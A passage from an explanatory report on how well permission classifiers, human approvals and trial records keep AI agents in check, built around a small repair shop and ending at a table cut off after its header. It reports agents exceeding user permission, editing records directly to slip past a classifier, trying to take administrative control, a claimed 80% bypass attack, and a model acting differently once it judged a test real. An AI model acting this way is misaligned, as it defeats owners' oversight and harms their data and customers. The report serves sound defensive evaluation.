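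### A test with ambiguous requests

An independent test in April 2026 produced a far higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which an agent could easily do too much. The tasks involved cancelling old computing jobs, deleting branches of code or stored files, and restarting services. Some requests named a single job, while others said only that the user's stale jobs "could use attention". Each test system also held similar items that the agent was not supposed to touch, and a fixed rule determined which items were off limits.

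The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond the user's permission, and the system let 115 of them (81%) through. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions (about 20%).

Part of the high miss rate comes from actions that never reached the classifier. The test systems' records of jobs and stored files were in the project folder, where Claude Code allows file edits without sending them to the classifier. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting an item, it often edited the record directly. Of the 253 actions, 93 were such edits, and 51 of those were unauthorised.

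The gap in coverage explains only a small part of the difference. Among the actions it examined, the classifier missed 64 of 91 unauthorised ones, or 70%. The ambiguity of the tasks probably explains most of these misses. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and a command to delete the wrong person's branch looks much like a command to delete the right one. The classifier would need information about who owned each branch, and the software had removed the search results that might have contained it. Anthropic's 52 cases came from everyday work, where it is often clearer which actions are permitted.

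The results also depend on the mix of tasks. Tasks that involved deleting stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without them the miss rate is 64%. Ji and colleagues ran each task once, with a single model as the agent, and used another model to label the actions. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely without a permission check and 32.8% with one. On tasks this ambiguous, giving the agent clearer instructions or narrower access would probably help more than adding the classifier.

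The 81% is not directly comparable with the 89% that the classifier stopped in the study with paid testers. That study used clearly dangerous commands and came four months later, after Anthropic had changed the classifier, for instance by showing it whether a code repository is public or private. Ji and colleagues warn that their figures apply to the April 2026 version.

### Attacks by outside testers

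Anthropic also had outside firms attack the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that after it made changes in response, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In the part of the test that used attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

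These figures come from Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no rates but describes problems that developers still have to solve, such as deciding what counts as a user's permission when a task runs for days.

Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models with the classifier on. Without it, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or less than once in 720 attempts. Because the models resisted almost all the attacks without the classifier, the test provides little evidence of how well the classifier works. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often, 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's reviewer. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and it used its own browser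 connection instead of either company's, which left out some of the companies' usual protections.

Testing against a fixed set of attacks also differs from facing an attacker who studies one product until something works. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, relays security researcher Johann Rehberger's claim that he found an attack on Claude Code that succeeds 80% of the time despite the classifier. In a few cases, the classifier even stopped the agent from halting the harmful program. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic replied that the classifier is a best-effort convenience, and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with control of network connections. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had already recommended isolated environments when the feature launched.

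### Ten dangerous actions among 10,000

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous and 9,990 harmless. Applying the measured rates gives the following averages.

| Check | Dangerous actions stopped, out of 10 | Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| A person, at the testers' overall rate | 1.4 | Not measured |
| A person, after 50 or more requests | 0.5 | Not measured |
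| Anthropic's classifier, at the rates of March 2026 | 8.3 (between 7 and 9, given the small sample) | 40 |
| Its first stage alone | 9.3 | 849 |
| The classifier, on commands like those in the tester study | 8.9 | Not measured |
| The classifier, on tasks like those of Ji and colleagues | 1.9 | 1,980 |

The last row is a pessimistic extreme, since few deployments consist entirely of ambiguous requests. It shows how much a classifier's benefit depends on the agent's tasks, so an owner can't choose a row from the product's published miss rate alone.

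At the March rates, the classifier blocks about 48 actions, of which only eight are dangerous. It blocks just 0.4% of harmless actions, but these are so much more common than dangerous ones that five out of six blocks are false alarms. This is tolerable in Claude Code because the agent usually finds another way and nobody has to respond. If all 48 went to a person, that person would soon learn that most of them were false alarms.

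Having a person approve every action would also take a long time. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision time on the simplest screen was 16 seconds. At that speed, a person would need about 44 hours to make 10,000 decisions, and at the testers' rate would stop one or two dangerous actions in that time.

In most rows, at least one dangerous action gets through, and that action could delete the database. A low miss rate reduces the expected number of failures but not the worst-case loss.

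### Approvals in a small trial

The repair shop requires human approval only for email to new addresses and changes to brake repairs, which might mean ten requests a week instead of 300. Yan's participants were no stricter with ten requests than with 18, which weakens the evidence that fewer requests make people more careful. But the owner has time to investigate ten requests properly, which nobody could do with 300.

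Each approval request should give the owner enough information to judge it. "Move booking 4417 to Monday" is easy to approve without thinking. A better request would add that the job is a brake repair, that the customer had asked for the earliest possible date, and that she would ride for six more days before anyone looked at the brakes. The software should take these facts from the booking system and the customer's email.

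If the answer to an approval request would always be no, the owner should block the action instead. The agent never needs to delete a booking, so asking for approval would only create chances to approve a deletion by mistake. Participants in Yan's study mostly chose to be asked and then approved the action.

The owner can also test the approval gate with the method from Anthropic's study. A deputy could occasionally insert a request that should be refused, such as sending a customer list to an unknown address. The software would be set to do nothing if the owner approved it. A few such tests cannot give a reliable miss rate, but one careless approval would show that the owner has stopped reading the requests.

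A classifier built for programmers would need changes to suit the shop. Anthropic's version treats the user's messages as evidence of permission, which makes sense when the user owns the code. But the shop's agent gets most of its messages from customers, and if the classifier took those as permission, a customer could authorize a voucher just by demanding one. The shop could give a second model the shop's voucher policy and have it flag unusual cases, but none of the published error rates would apply.

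The voucher tool's limits hold even if the owner approves every request without reading it and the second model fails to detect any trick.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The same article reports that people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, but those testers were answering a stream of requests on a project that was not theirs. An engineer who sets aside ten minutes to check one database change is doing a different job. Anthropic also said in March that the classifier was not a drop-in replacement for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. None of these experiments measured how well people do at that kind of review.

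## Usage records and surveys of people who build agents

Researchers decided which actions a person had to review in the approval experiments, but in daily work people can change this themselves by turning off approval requests or writing rules that let certain commands run without approval. Anthropic's records from Claude Code show how often users make these changes. In surveys, people who build agents describe the limits they set and explain why they set them.

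### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. One is a random sample of 998,481 tool requests from thousands of customers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't tell which of these requests belong to the same task. The other comes from Claude Code, where the company can follow a session from beginning to end. The researchers couldn't read the conversations because of privacy rules, so Claude judged, for example, how complex a task was and whether a person was involved.

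At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could let it run a whole session without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.

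Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's employees, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. On this reading, users gave the agent more freedom because its work improved.

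The same figures could also mean that people have stopped paying attention. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue" and two ways users escape it. They can set up a sandbox, which someone has to reconfigure for each new capability, or use a setting that skips every check and needs no upkeep. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users intervene only slightly more often. Even at their higher rate, 91 turns in 100 run without interruption. Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

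Anthropic treats more interruptions by customers as a sign of active monitoring, and fewer interventions by its own staff as a sign of success. Both interpretations may be right, but a count can't show whether people are paying attention if both a rise and a fall can be good signs.

Experienced users may also differ from newcomers in other ways. The approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start, and dissatisfied users may have stopped using it. Some of the rise may also come from users who always wanted fewer approval requests but took time to find the setting.

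Both readings can be true of the same person. A programmer may have good reason to trust the agent to run tests, and because of that trust may not notice when it proposes to delete a database.

### Safeguards in customers' own agents

In the sample from customers' software, 80% of tool requests came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the requests, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

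Anthropic regards its estimate of human involvement as an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none, for instance when an agent was analysing a message someone had written. But customers may have safeguards that Anthropic cannot see. Human involvement fell from 87% of requests on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Checking each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

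The 0.8% average is a poor guide to how often any particular agent takes irreversible actions. The sample counts each tool request, so an agent that edits 500 files has 500 times the weight of one that sends a single email, and software development accounts for nearly half of the requests. If the repair shop's agent makes five tool requests per task and only the last, sending an email, is irreversible, its rate is 20%, or 25 times the average. The owner can count the irreversible actions in the shop's log.

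### Approvals and standing permissions in mid-2026

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, an attentive user who refused only those would approve 99.9%.

Users reject 39% of the plans the agent writes before it starts work. Anthropic contrasts the two figures to suggest that people examine plans more carefully. They probably do, since a plan describes the whole job in one place, whereas permission requests can come dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of other work. But a plan also contains more to object to, and rejecting a clumsy design doesn't necessarily show that someone would notice a dangerous command.

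Many users no longer see the requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of the active users who run Claude Code from a command line had written at least one standing rule that lets shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs other programs. Anthropic considers interpreter rules practically equivalent to allowing everything. For example, a user tired of approving tests might allow all commands that begin with "python", and the agent could then write a Python program that deletes a folder and run it without asking. If the 5% and 43% refer to all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written one this broad.

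The share of users with such standing rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of the harm, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a live database, and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

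Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested. With the action classifier, the figure was 2.4%. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This agrees with the controlled study, in which the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, but it is much weaker evidence of what caused the difference. Anthropic doesn't say that it assigned users to the two modes at random, and people choose a mode partly by how risky the work is. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website about three satisfied customers, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto says that he leaves the classifier's mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do the same, the sessions with manual approval contain more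 work that could cause serious harm, and they would look worse even if both checks were equally good.

The comparison could also understate the classifier's advantage. Vorwerck reports that the agent works nine times as long between interruptions with the classifier as under the previous default. If sessions with the classifier also contain more actions, they offer more opportunities for harm.

The percentages also refer only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say how many sessions were flagged in each mode. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the others. Then 6.3% of 100 is about six harmful sessions and 2.4% of 300 is about seven, so the mode with the lower percentage would have slightly more harmful sessions. Without the real counts, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how often either mode leads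 to serious harm.

### What builders report

People who build agents for others describe tighter limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) analyses 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot, out of 306 responses collected between July and October 2025. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent took before a person had to intervene, 68% said at most ten (Wilson interval about 56% to 79%) and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check whether outputs were correct.

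Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, which said they limited the number of steps their agents take because agents plan unpredictably, hard problems produce more errors, and long runs take time. Sixteen of the 20 fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent investigates faults in live systems and writes a report for an engineer, but cannot change anything. Some teams began with their own employees as users, since mistakes have less serious consequences there and an expert is nearby.

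The interviewed teams prioritized quality over security and relied on limiting what their agents could do for protection, although 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data. A team that later lets a read-only agent make changes, just to save time, therefore also removes one of its main security measures, possibly without having thought of read-only access as a security measure.

The sample leans towards people interested in the subject. Pan and colleagues recruited survey respondents through a summit, a meetup, an online course and professional networks, and found their first interviewees among their own contacts. They also studied only systems that had reached at least a pilot, which leaves out projects that failed earlier.

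A smaller study suggests why such limits come under pressure. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies, chosen through professional networks for their knowledge of these tools. Seven companies had gone no further than coding assistants in production, four gave agents bounded tasks such as code review, and one had several agents working together. The agents often lacked knowledge that was scattered across company documents, and no automatic test could establish whether their output matched what people had intended. Human review therefore remained the check that companies trusted, and it became a bottleneck as agents produced more. That bottleneck gives a team a reason to loosen its review even if the agent has not improved.

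Developers' own accounts also sound more cautious than Claude Code's records. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely by themselves, and 60% said they block unapproved changes to systems. Respondents selected themselves by answering an open invitation on the company's blog, *Human input needed* (2026). They also used many different products, so their answers can't be matched with the 62% of Claude Code users who had loosened their checks. But both findings could hold even for the same people, because someone who clicked "don't ask again" in March may sincerely believe in April that they approve every change.

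### How permissions widen without a decision

When a user allows a command for one task, the rule usually stays in the settings file and applies to later tasks, which may involve more valuable data. Claude Code suspends the broadest of these rules while the classifier is on, but they stay in the file and apply again when the user switches to another mode. The supplier can also change the checks, as Anthropic did when it made the classifier the default for many users who had not chosen another setting.

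The repair shop could lose its approval gate in a similar way, through two small decisions made for convenience, without the owner ever deciding to abandon it. Suppose that most of its ten weekly approval requests are for email to new addresses. A parts supplier writes from several addresses, so the owner exempts everyone at that company. Later, customers keep writing from second accounts, so the owner also exempts a large public mail provider. Requests fall to one a week, which feels like an improvement. But anyone can open an account with that provider, so the agent can now send a customer's details to a stranger without approval.

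To notice this, a team needs records of the agent's permissions as well as its actions. Many teams keep only some of these records. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a public survey of 1,340 people conducted in late 2025, 89% said their organisation had some means of observing its agents, 62% could trace individual steps, and 52.4% tested agents on prepared examples. LangChain sells tools for such monitoring, and 63% of its respondents worked in technology, so the figures may be higher than they would be among ordinary small businesses.

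A small team can manage with five records, most of which software can produce automatically.

| Record | What to compare | What it can reveal in the repair shop |
|---|---|---|
| A dated copy of all settings, limits and instructions | This week's copy with last week's, and with the one from launch | The exemption for the mail provider |
| A note of who changed a permission, why, and until when | Exceptions whose reason has passed | An exemption for a supplier the shop no longer uses |
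| The share of tasks that run without any approval | The trend over several weeks | Requests falling from ten a week to one |
| Each approval request, the answer and the time taken | Refusals and response times, early and late in the trial | Approvals that take two seconds |
| Each action that a tool or classifier blocked | What the agent was trying to do | Repeated attempts to email addresses outside the customer records |

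Copies of the settings are the easiest of these to keep and probably the most useful. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), the configuration files of some coding agents show which actions an agent may take on its own. Ordinary software can highlight every line that differs between two versions of such a file. Comparing the current version with the one used at launch matters because small changes can add up, even if each looks reasonable compared with the previous week's version. If a supplier keeps some settings on its own servers, a changed default will not show up in the file, so the owner should also record the product version and approval mode at the start of each session.

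Records of blocked actions show what an agent would have done with wider permissions. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account, and a classifier blocked it. Gusto's team found at least one such block in roughly 10% of its sessions after mid-May 2026. Either a reckless agent or an oversensitive classifier could produce that rate, so someone has to read a sample of the blocked actions to find out which.

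## How much a clean trial record proves

Suppose the repair shop's agent completes its first 600 tasks, two weeks of work, without a serious failure such as dropping a brake repair or sending one customer's details to another. The owner now wants it to answer email for four more branches, which would raise its load to 1,500 tasks a week. The less likely it is that an agent that sometimes fails would get through 600 tasks by luck, the more the record supports this expansion.

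### The rule of three

If each task has a chance p of serious failure, and failures are independent, meaning that a failure in one task doesn't change the chance of failure in another, then the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails in 1% of tasks would complete a run of 600 without a failure only about once in 400 runs, so that failure rate is hard to believe after 600 clean tasks. But a rate of 0.1% can't be ruled out, because an agent with that rate would produce the same record 55% of the time.

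Statisticians often draw the line at the failure rate that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it in 1995 for surgeons reporting complication rates of zero, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They advised using it when there are more than 30 cases.

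For the shop's 600 tasks, the upper bound is 3/600, or 0.5%. At 1,500 tasks a week, that rate would mean seven or eight serious failures a week. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but two clean weeks are too short a trial to establish that. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the agent would need about 30,000 clean tasks, which would take 100 weeks at 300 a week.

The number n should include only tasks in which someone would have noticed a failure. A customer who arrives on the wrong day will complain, so nearly every booking counts. But an email containing a stranger's phone number might go unnoticed, so for that kind of failure only the tasks the owner reads count. Apart from vouchers, the owner reads 30 tasks a week in the log, or 60 in two weeks, which gives a bound of 3/60, or 5%. Reading the other 540 tasks could lower the bound to 0.5% without extending the trial.

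### What one failure changes

If the agent has failed once, the upper bound is the rate at which a trial would have one failure or none only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

Solving this numerically gives about 4.7/n. The same method works for larger numbers of failures.

| Serious failures seen | Upper bound | With 600 tasks | Tasks needed to support a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Weeks at 300 tasks a week |
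|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.50% | 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.79% | 47,400 | 158 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 1.05% | 63,000 | 210 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 1.29% | 77,500 | 258 |

One failure raises the bound by only about three-fifths, because the clean record had proved so little. It changes the owner's best single estimate more, from zero to 1 in 600, which means two or three failures a week at the larger volume.

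After a failure, the owner will probably fix the cause and want to restart the count from zero, as if the failure no longer mattered. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that a long run without failures seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it. If the owner rewrites the agent's instructions after 400 tasks and the next 200 are clean, the corrected agent has a record of 200 tasks, and the bound on its failure rate is 1.5%.

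Restarting a trial can also produce a clean record by chance. An agent that fails on one task in 300 has about a 13% chance of a clean fortnight, so an owner who restarts after every failure will eventually get one, even if none of the fixes helped.

### Rare failures and the limits of testing

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft and power stations long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli (1993), considers a control system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

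Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance that a system will run for a further time t without failure after a clean period t₀. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, it is t₀/(t₀ + t). The chance of a second clean period as long as the first is therefore one half. After 600 clean tasks, the shop's chance of a clean first week at the larger volume of 1,500 tasks would be 600/(600 + 1,500), or 29%. The formula assumes that very high failure rates are as plausible beforehand as low ones, which is too pessimistic for most agents. But Littlewood and Strigini argue that other methods give answers within a factor of ten of this one unless the observer has very strong prior evidence.

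Progress also slows down because testers meet the most frequent faults first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. In tests of one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.6 between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In the repair shop, a month of correcting drafts may remove the mistakes that customers trigger every day but leave the ones they trigger once a year.

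The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the equation behind the rule of three to calculate that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars had some fatal crashes, showing that they were 20% safer than human drivers would take about five billion miles. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars were no worse than human drivers on those measures.

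The shop can tolerate far more than one failure in a billion, but it has very little traffic, so faster testing could help. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a month could be tested to their standard in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. The shop could likewise run 30,000 invented emails through its sandbox in a few days. But someone has to judge whether each answer was right, as Butler and Finelli also note, and at a minute per email that would take 500 hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that cheap computing has made huge simulated tests feasible, so the doubt shifts to whether the test environment and the method of judging answers can be trusted. For an agent, that environment includes simulated customers, who are more cooperative than real ones.

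### Why a real record proves less than the formula suggests

The rule of three assumes independent failures, but an agent's failures often share a cause. Suppose the shop closes for a public holiday that nobody has entered in the booking system. This does no harm for two ordinary weeks, but in the week of the holiday the agent moves 20 customers to the day the shop is closed. The 600 clean tasks included no holiday, so they gave no evidence of how the agent would handle one.

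None of Trajectory Labs' 720 prompt injection attempts against Claude models succeeded with the action classifier on, which suggests an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate. But the attempts covered 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, and repetitions of one attack are likely to end the same way. Counting each scenario once raises the bound to about 4%.

Neither figure predicts what a determined attacker could do, as Johann Rehberger's claimed attack on Claude Code suggests. The formula applies to future tasks that arrive in the same mixture as those in the trial, but an attacker looks for the task most likely to fail and sends it repeatedly. Someone who finds the wording that triggers a weakness can cause a failure every time, even if ordinary customers would trigger it only once in a million emails.

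A new model also interrupts the count. The agent in Anthropic's office shop ran on three different models between the spring and December of 2025, so even a busy deployment may not reach 30,000 tasks before its supplier replaces the model. The old record still has some value after an update, since the tools, instructions and customers are the same. But Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity between two pieces of software, and without one an owner cannot calculate how many of the old tasks to count.

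The largest gap is between the tasks in a trial and the more important ones an owner hopes to add later. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and give the example of operating systems, which are much more reliable at some sites than at others. If the shop's agent has moved 600 bookings but never handled an insurance claim, n is zero for insurance claims. The people it deals with may also change. Few customers would spend an evening trying to trick it out of a $20 voucher, but more would try for a $900 frame. After Project Vend's agent had mostly stopped giving things away to Anthropic's employees, it gave a PlayStation 5 to journalists.

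A failure in a trial is stronger evidence about new tasks than a success is. When an agent makes up payment details in a snack shop, the owner of any shop has reason to check for invented details, because the model could do the same with other records. A snack shop trial without such errors is much weaker evidence of how the agent would handle payroll.

A model may also behave differently if it concludes that it is in a test. In Anthropic's security tests, one model stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real, although another carried on. These are only two cases, but the first model's judgement about its surroundings changed what it did. A model could easily tell that a sandbox full of customers called Test One and Test Two was a test. It might then be more or less careful than in live use, so the owner can't correct for the difference by adding a safety margin.

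### The same task, several times

A smaller number of tasks can be even more misleading. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time has about a 36% chance of completing 50 tasks in a row (0.98^50 = 0.364). So 50 successes at a demonstration could easily come from an agent that would fail six times a week in the repair shop.

The average success rate also doesn't show which tasks fail. Given ten equally common kinds of request, one agent might succeed on nine and always fail on the tenth, while another fails at random on 10% of all requests. Both succeed 90% of the time. The owner can send the kind of request the first agent fails on to a person, but can't tell which of the second agent's answers to check.

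Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this difference by running each task five times. If p̂ is the share of runs that succeed, the task's consistency score is (2p̂ − 1)². Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. An agent that approves the same refund request three times and refuses it twice would score near the bottom of the scale.

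The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked on 165 research tasks from a test called GAIA and 26 airline customer service tasks from another called τ-bench. The researchers left out 24 other τ-bench tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. They also reworded each request in five ways, changed the format of the tools' data, and gave tools a 20% chance of failing.

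Over those two years the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer service tasks and almost none on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often failed it on some runs, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. The newest models broke far fewer rules in the customer service tasks. Across all the models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a concern for a shop that lets an agent issue vouchers.

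Rabanser and colleagues also asked the agents how confident they were after each task. Recent models' confidence matched their average success rate better than older models' did. But on GAIA, recent models were not noticeably better at giving higher confidence to tasks they got right than to those they got wrong, and some of the latest were worse. An instruction to pass uncertain cases to the owner depends on this ability.

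These results are limited in several ways. The customer service part covered only 26 tasks, another language model judged the rule violations, and each test used only one kind of scaffolding. The researchers did not test attacks. They also reduced the randomness in the models' output where they could, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be with ordinary settings.

The repair shop's owner could use the same method by taking 20 old emails, removing the customers' details, and running each email through the sandbox five times, with the wording changed in some runs. If the agent offers a voucher in three of an email's five runs, the policy is probably unclear, even if no customer has complained yet. These 100 runs cover only 20 situations, so the owner should not add them to the clean record as 100 tasks.

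Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a sandbox to real use. They consider these scores necessary but warn that treating them as sufficient could justify premature deployment. They also think the threshold should depend on whether a person checks the agent's work or the agent acts on its own. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful for drafting replies that a person checks, but unacceptable if it sends them itself.

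### Evidence beyond the count

One could object that the rule of three leaves out almost everything the owner knows, since it gives the same bound for a careful agent with narrow permissions as for a careless one with the owner's password. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes this objection in general terms and recommends including earlier evidence in the calculation. It argues that "It is better to be candid than conservative" and that cautious upper bounds can lead to bad decisions when people use them in further calculations.

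Suppose that records from similar shops using the same model and tools were worth 5,000 clean tasks. Adding the shop's own 600 would bring the total to 5,600 and lower the bound to about 0.05%, a tenth of the bound from the shop's record alone. At the larger volume, that is less than one serious failure a week. But nearly nine-tenths of the evidence comes from the other shops, so the conclusion depends mostly on whether they really are similar and whether their owners would have noticed and reported failures.

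A supplier's list of successful customers is weaker evidence than such records. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n attempts, someone who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successful customers, the next deployment still has a 1 in 12 chance of going badly, even if the supplier hasn't left out any failures. They also found that combining a good history with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, though not dramatically more.

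Near misses provide information sooner than accidents because they are more common. In a discussion of the driving study among safety engineers, Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. Bishop argued that seat belts and air bags will still keep many crashes from being fatal in driverless cars, and that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only if the cars meet the same conditions as often as human drivers do.

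In the shop, a near miss is a draft that the owner corrects before sending or a request that a tool refuses. Suppose the owner had to remove another customer's phone number from six of the 600 drafts. The shop would have had no leaks, but about 1% of emails would leak a number if the agent sent them itself. The owner could therefore learn far more about the risk from the six near misses than from the absence of accidents.

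The owner can also create rare situations to test the agent. Suppose about one email in 1,000 comes from someone pretending to be a customer. Two weeks of ordinary work would probably contain none, but the owner could write 100 such emails and run them in the sandbox. If the agent handled all 100 correctly, the rule of three would put its failure rate on them at no more than 3%. Since only one email in 1,000 is of this kind, that amounts to at most three such failures per 100,000 tasks. Showing this with ordinary traffic would take 100,000 clean tasks, or more than six years.

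That calculation is reliable only if the 100 emails differ in ways that matter and the frequency stays at one in 1,000, which it wouldn't if an attacker started sending ten forged emails a day. If the owner used a cautious upper bound for that frequency too, the result would be more pessimistic than either bound alone, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes. The test also doesn't cover situations that the owner didn't think of.

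### Steps that a limit on loss can justify

All these methods still leave the failure rate uncertain, but for vouchers the owner doesn't need to know it. The voucher tool issues at most $200 a week, so even if the agent handled 1,500 tasks and every voucher it gave was undeserved, the shop would lose at most $200 a week. An owner who can afford that could approve the larger volume on the first day of the trial, before the agent has any record. However, genuine complaints from five branches would use up the $200 sooner.

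Without a limit, the owner would have to rely entirely on the record to take the same step. Suppose the owner wanted the agent to refund repairs at an average of $150 each. The 600 clean tasks are consistent with about seven serious failures a week, and if each were a wrong refund, the shop would lose more than $1,000 a week. The loss could be larger if refunds fail more often than the trial's tasks did or if someone finds a way to trick the agent. With a limit of $300 a week in the refund tool, the owner could let the agent try refunds and find out how often it gets them wrong.

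The limit is also software and can fail, but it only has to add up amounts and compare the total with a fixed number. Littlewood and Strigini count simplicity among the few things that justify more confidence in a design than testing alone does. The owner can also test the limit in minutes, whereas no similar check exists for a language model judging whether a customer deserves a voucher.

Someone still has to decide how much loss is acceptable. Littlewood and Strigini recommend being open about this decision when tests can't support a strict requirement. The people responsible can set a less demanding requirement for the early life of a system and present it as a choice about risk, without claiming that the evidence proves more than it does. A shop that accepts a loss of $200 a week is making this kind of choice on a small scale.

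No tool can cap the harm from some failures, such as telling a customer that she can ride home on a brake that has started to grind. If only five of the 600 emails asked about safety and the agent answered all five correctly, its failure rate on such questions could still be as high as 45% by the exact formula.

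## Signs that a deployment has outgrown its safeguards, and what to do then

The repair shop's limits suit one shop, 300 tasks a week and $20 vouchers. If the owner adds four branches, a refund tool or a newer model, those limits may no longer fit. This may go unnoticed, because permissions often widen through small changes that seem convenient. The owner can guard against this by writing review triggers before the trial begins. These are conditions that halt or narrow a deployment until someone has reconsidered its safeguards.

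### Eight review triggers

| Trigger | Measurable form in the repair shop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
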